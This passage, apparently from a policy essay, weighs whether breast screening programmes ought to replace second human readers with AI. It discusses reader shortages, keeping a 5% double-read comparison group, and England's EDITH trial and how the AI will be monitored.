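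It is unclear whether AI would do much to ease the shortage of radiologists soon. The Royal College of Radiologists says it will not meet the immediate need for staff, and in Norway screening takes up only a small part of radiologists' time. A programme that lets its second readers go would also find it hard to reverse the decision. It would lose its fallback during failures and the human results it uses to judge the software.

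Programmes that already have enough readers and few false positives have the strongest case for waiting to adopt AI, because they have less to gain from it and more to lose. The case for AI is stronger where a shortage of readers delays results or prevents double reading, because AI should then be compared with that poorer service.

A programme could also adopt AI but keep two human readers for a random 5% of women. In the UK, that would be about 105,000 women a year. The extra readings would take roughly 1,700 hours, about one full-time reader's working year, not counting arbitration. These women would form a permanent comparison group large enough to reveal a serious fall in sensitivity once the interval cancers were known. Their later diagnoses could also help to measure overdiagnosis.

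Britain has chosen to test AI before deciding whether to adopt it. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial, EDITH, costs £10 million. That is less than half of one year's savings in the economic model. According to the ISRCTN registry, the researchers will record how often the AI fails, as well as cancers and recalls, and they aim to develop a method of monitoring it nationwide. The main results will come before the count of interval cancers is complete, so the government may face pressure to decide before it knows how many cancers each method missed.
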